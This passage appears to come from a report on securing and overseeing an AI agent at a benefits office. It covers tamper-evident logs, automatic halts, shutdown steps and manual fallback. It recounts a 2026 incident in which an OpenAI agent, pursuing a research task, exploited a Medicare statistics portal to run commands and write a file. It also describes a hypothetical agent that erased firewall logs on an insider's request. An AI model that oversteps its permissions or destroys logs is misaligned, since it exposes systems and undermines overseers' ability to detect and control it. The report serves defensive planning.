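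The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving priority to cases where a control or a human reviewer has refused an action, and setting rules that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. In later advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt the agent. The benefits office could have its gateway stop the agent after three refused lookups in an hour, without waiting for a person. Some of these stops will be false alarms, and a clerk should be able to restart the agent only after reading the letters involved.

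The agent must not be able to change the log. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the organisation has given it permission to write almost anywhere. At the benefits office, only the gateway can add entries. Each entry can include a digest of the one before, so that anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later ones. The office should keep a copy of the latest digest somewhere else, so that it can detect an intruder who does recalculate them.

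A log can lose entries even without an attack. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and when eight did, 31.32% disappeared. Making the programs take turns prevented the losses in further tests, but each entry took about 4.5 times as long to write. The benefits office may run several copies of its agent at once, so it should number the entries and check for gaps.

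Searching a plain log file also gets slower as it grows. In Jing's first version, finding the oldest entry among 50,000 took 676 milliseconds. If the benefits agent produced five entries per letter, the log would reach 50,000 entries in less than four days, so the office needs an indexed database from the start.

Logs can also become a large new store of personal data. If the office logged the full text of every letter, record and reply, a year's log would cover about 750,000 letters, and an intruder who could read it would bypass the case-bound tokens completely. The main log should therefore contain reference numbers and digests instead of the text. Investigators can use these to find the original letter and the sent reply in the claimant's file, which the office already has to protect.

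Investigators sometimes also need the exact text the model received and produced. The office could encrypt this text, store it separately for 30 days and require two people to open it. A shorter period would protect claimants better, but the evidence might be deleted before the office discovered an attack. The office should also log every search of these stores, because staff could misuse them.

### An outside agent in the Medicare statistics portal

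The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government network in 2026 had no role in any of the country's public services. It got in through a statistics website in June, and the agency responsible didn't know about the breach for almost three months. OpenAI and the government said the agent took unauthorised steps to finish its task, and neither gave prompt injection as the cause.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

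| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the mailbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
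| 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident |

OpenAI explained by email that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, personal information or login details. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government also had no evidence of access to personal information when it announced the incident, though investigations were continuing.

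An outsider's agent ran instructions on a government portal's server and wrote a file there. That makes it hard to accept Defence Minister Richard Marles's statement, reported in Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), that the system was not compromised "in any way". But the portal held health statistics rather than patients' files, which limited what the agent could find.

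Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking so long and for writing to a general government mailbox. According to Information Age, the mailbox was meant for security tip-offs from the public, so OpenAI had used a recognised channel, though a poor one for such important news. The agency was also slow. Its staff first saw the email about 35 and a half hours after OpenAI sent it, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

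The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's later *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, designed and tested for malicious attacks, didn't suit this new kind of incident. Staff were unsure how novel the incident was, so the government was slow to consider its wider consequences.

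PM&C recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but doing so created no new reporting duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). By then OpenAI had apologised to members of parliament and described new internal safety measures, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

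Narrowing the permissions of the benefits office's own agent wouldn't stop an intruder like this one, which needed no account. The office also has to repair its public websites and keep them separate from claimants' records. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that Australian departments had to urgently review the security of their outdated systems after the breach.

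The office should also have someone read security reports at night and at weekends. If it received an email warning that someone was copying records at five lookups a second, and nobody read it for 35.5 hours, that person would copy another 639,000 records.

### When the office has to stop the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to prepare and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack on an agent. The benefits office could use this sequence:

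1. Revoke the agent's tokens and remove it from the registry, so that it can't get new ones.
2. Cut its outgoing links at the gateway, including the one to the model provider, and hold any replies still waiting on the mail server.
3. Preserve the logs, the suspicious letters, the agent's stored notes and the rules in force at the time. The office normally deletes each virtual machine after one letter, so the stop switch should also pause these deletions.
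4. Find the affected records, starting from the first suspicious letter instead of the first alarm. Investigators should list what the agent read, sent and changed, and then look for similar wording in other letters.
5. Notify the regulator, the supplier and the people affected.
6. Continue the service by hand until the repaired agent has passed its tests again.

The office should authorize the person on duty to take the first two steps without waiting for a manager. If the alarm proves false, the office loses a few hours of automated replies. Because the agent has its own identity and gateway, staff can stop it without touching the rest of the network, whereas the HSE had to switch off everything.

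For the fourth step, the log should list names as well as give a total. A lookup doesn't prove that a record left the office, so investigators should compare lookups with outgoing messages. If they can't tell what happened to a record, they should treat it as exposed. They also need to restore any altered details before contacting claimants, or the warning might go to an address the attacker supplied.

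The UK GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. The organisation can report what it knows before it has established the full extent of the breach, and add details later. It must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

Continuing the work by hand is the step organisations are most likely to neglect. *Management of cyber security incidents*, a 2024 Australian audit, found that neither Services Australia nor AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, was well placed to keep working or recover after a significant cyber incident.

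If a clerk needs six minutes to read and answer a letter, an office that receives 3,000 letters a day would need 40 clerks working seven and a half hours each to answer them without the agent. With only ten clerks, it could answer 750 a day, and its backlog would grow by 2,250 a day. It would need a way to find the urgent letters first, such as a separate sorting tool with no access to records. It should also rehearse by switching the agent off for a day, since clerks who haven't answered a letter for a year will be slow when they have to do it again.
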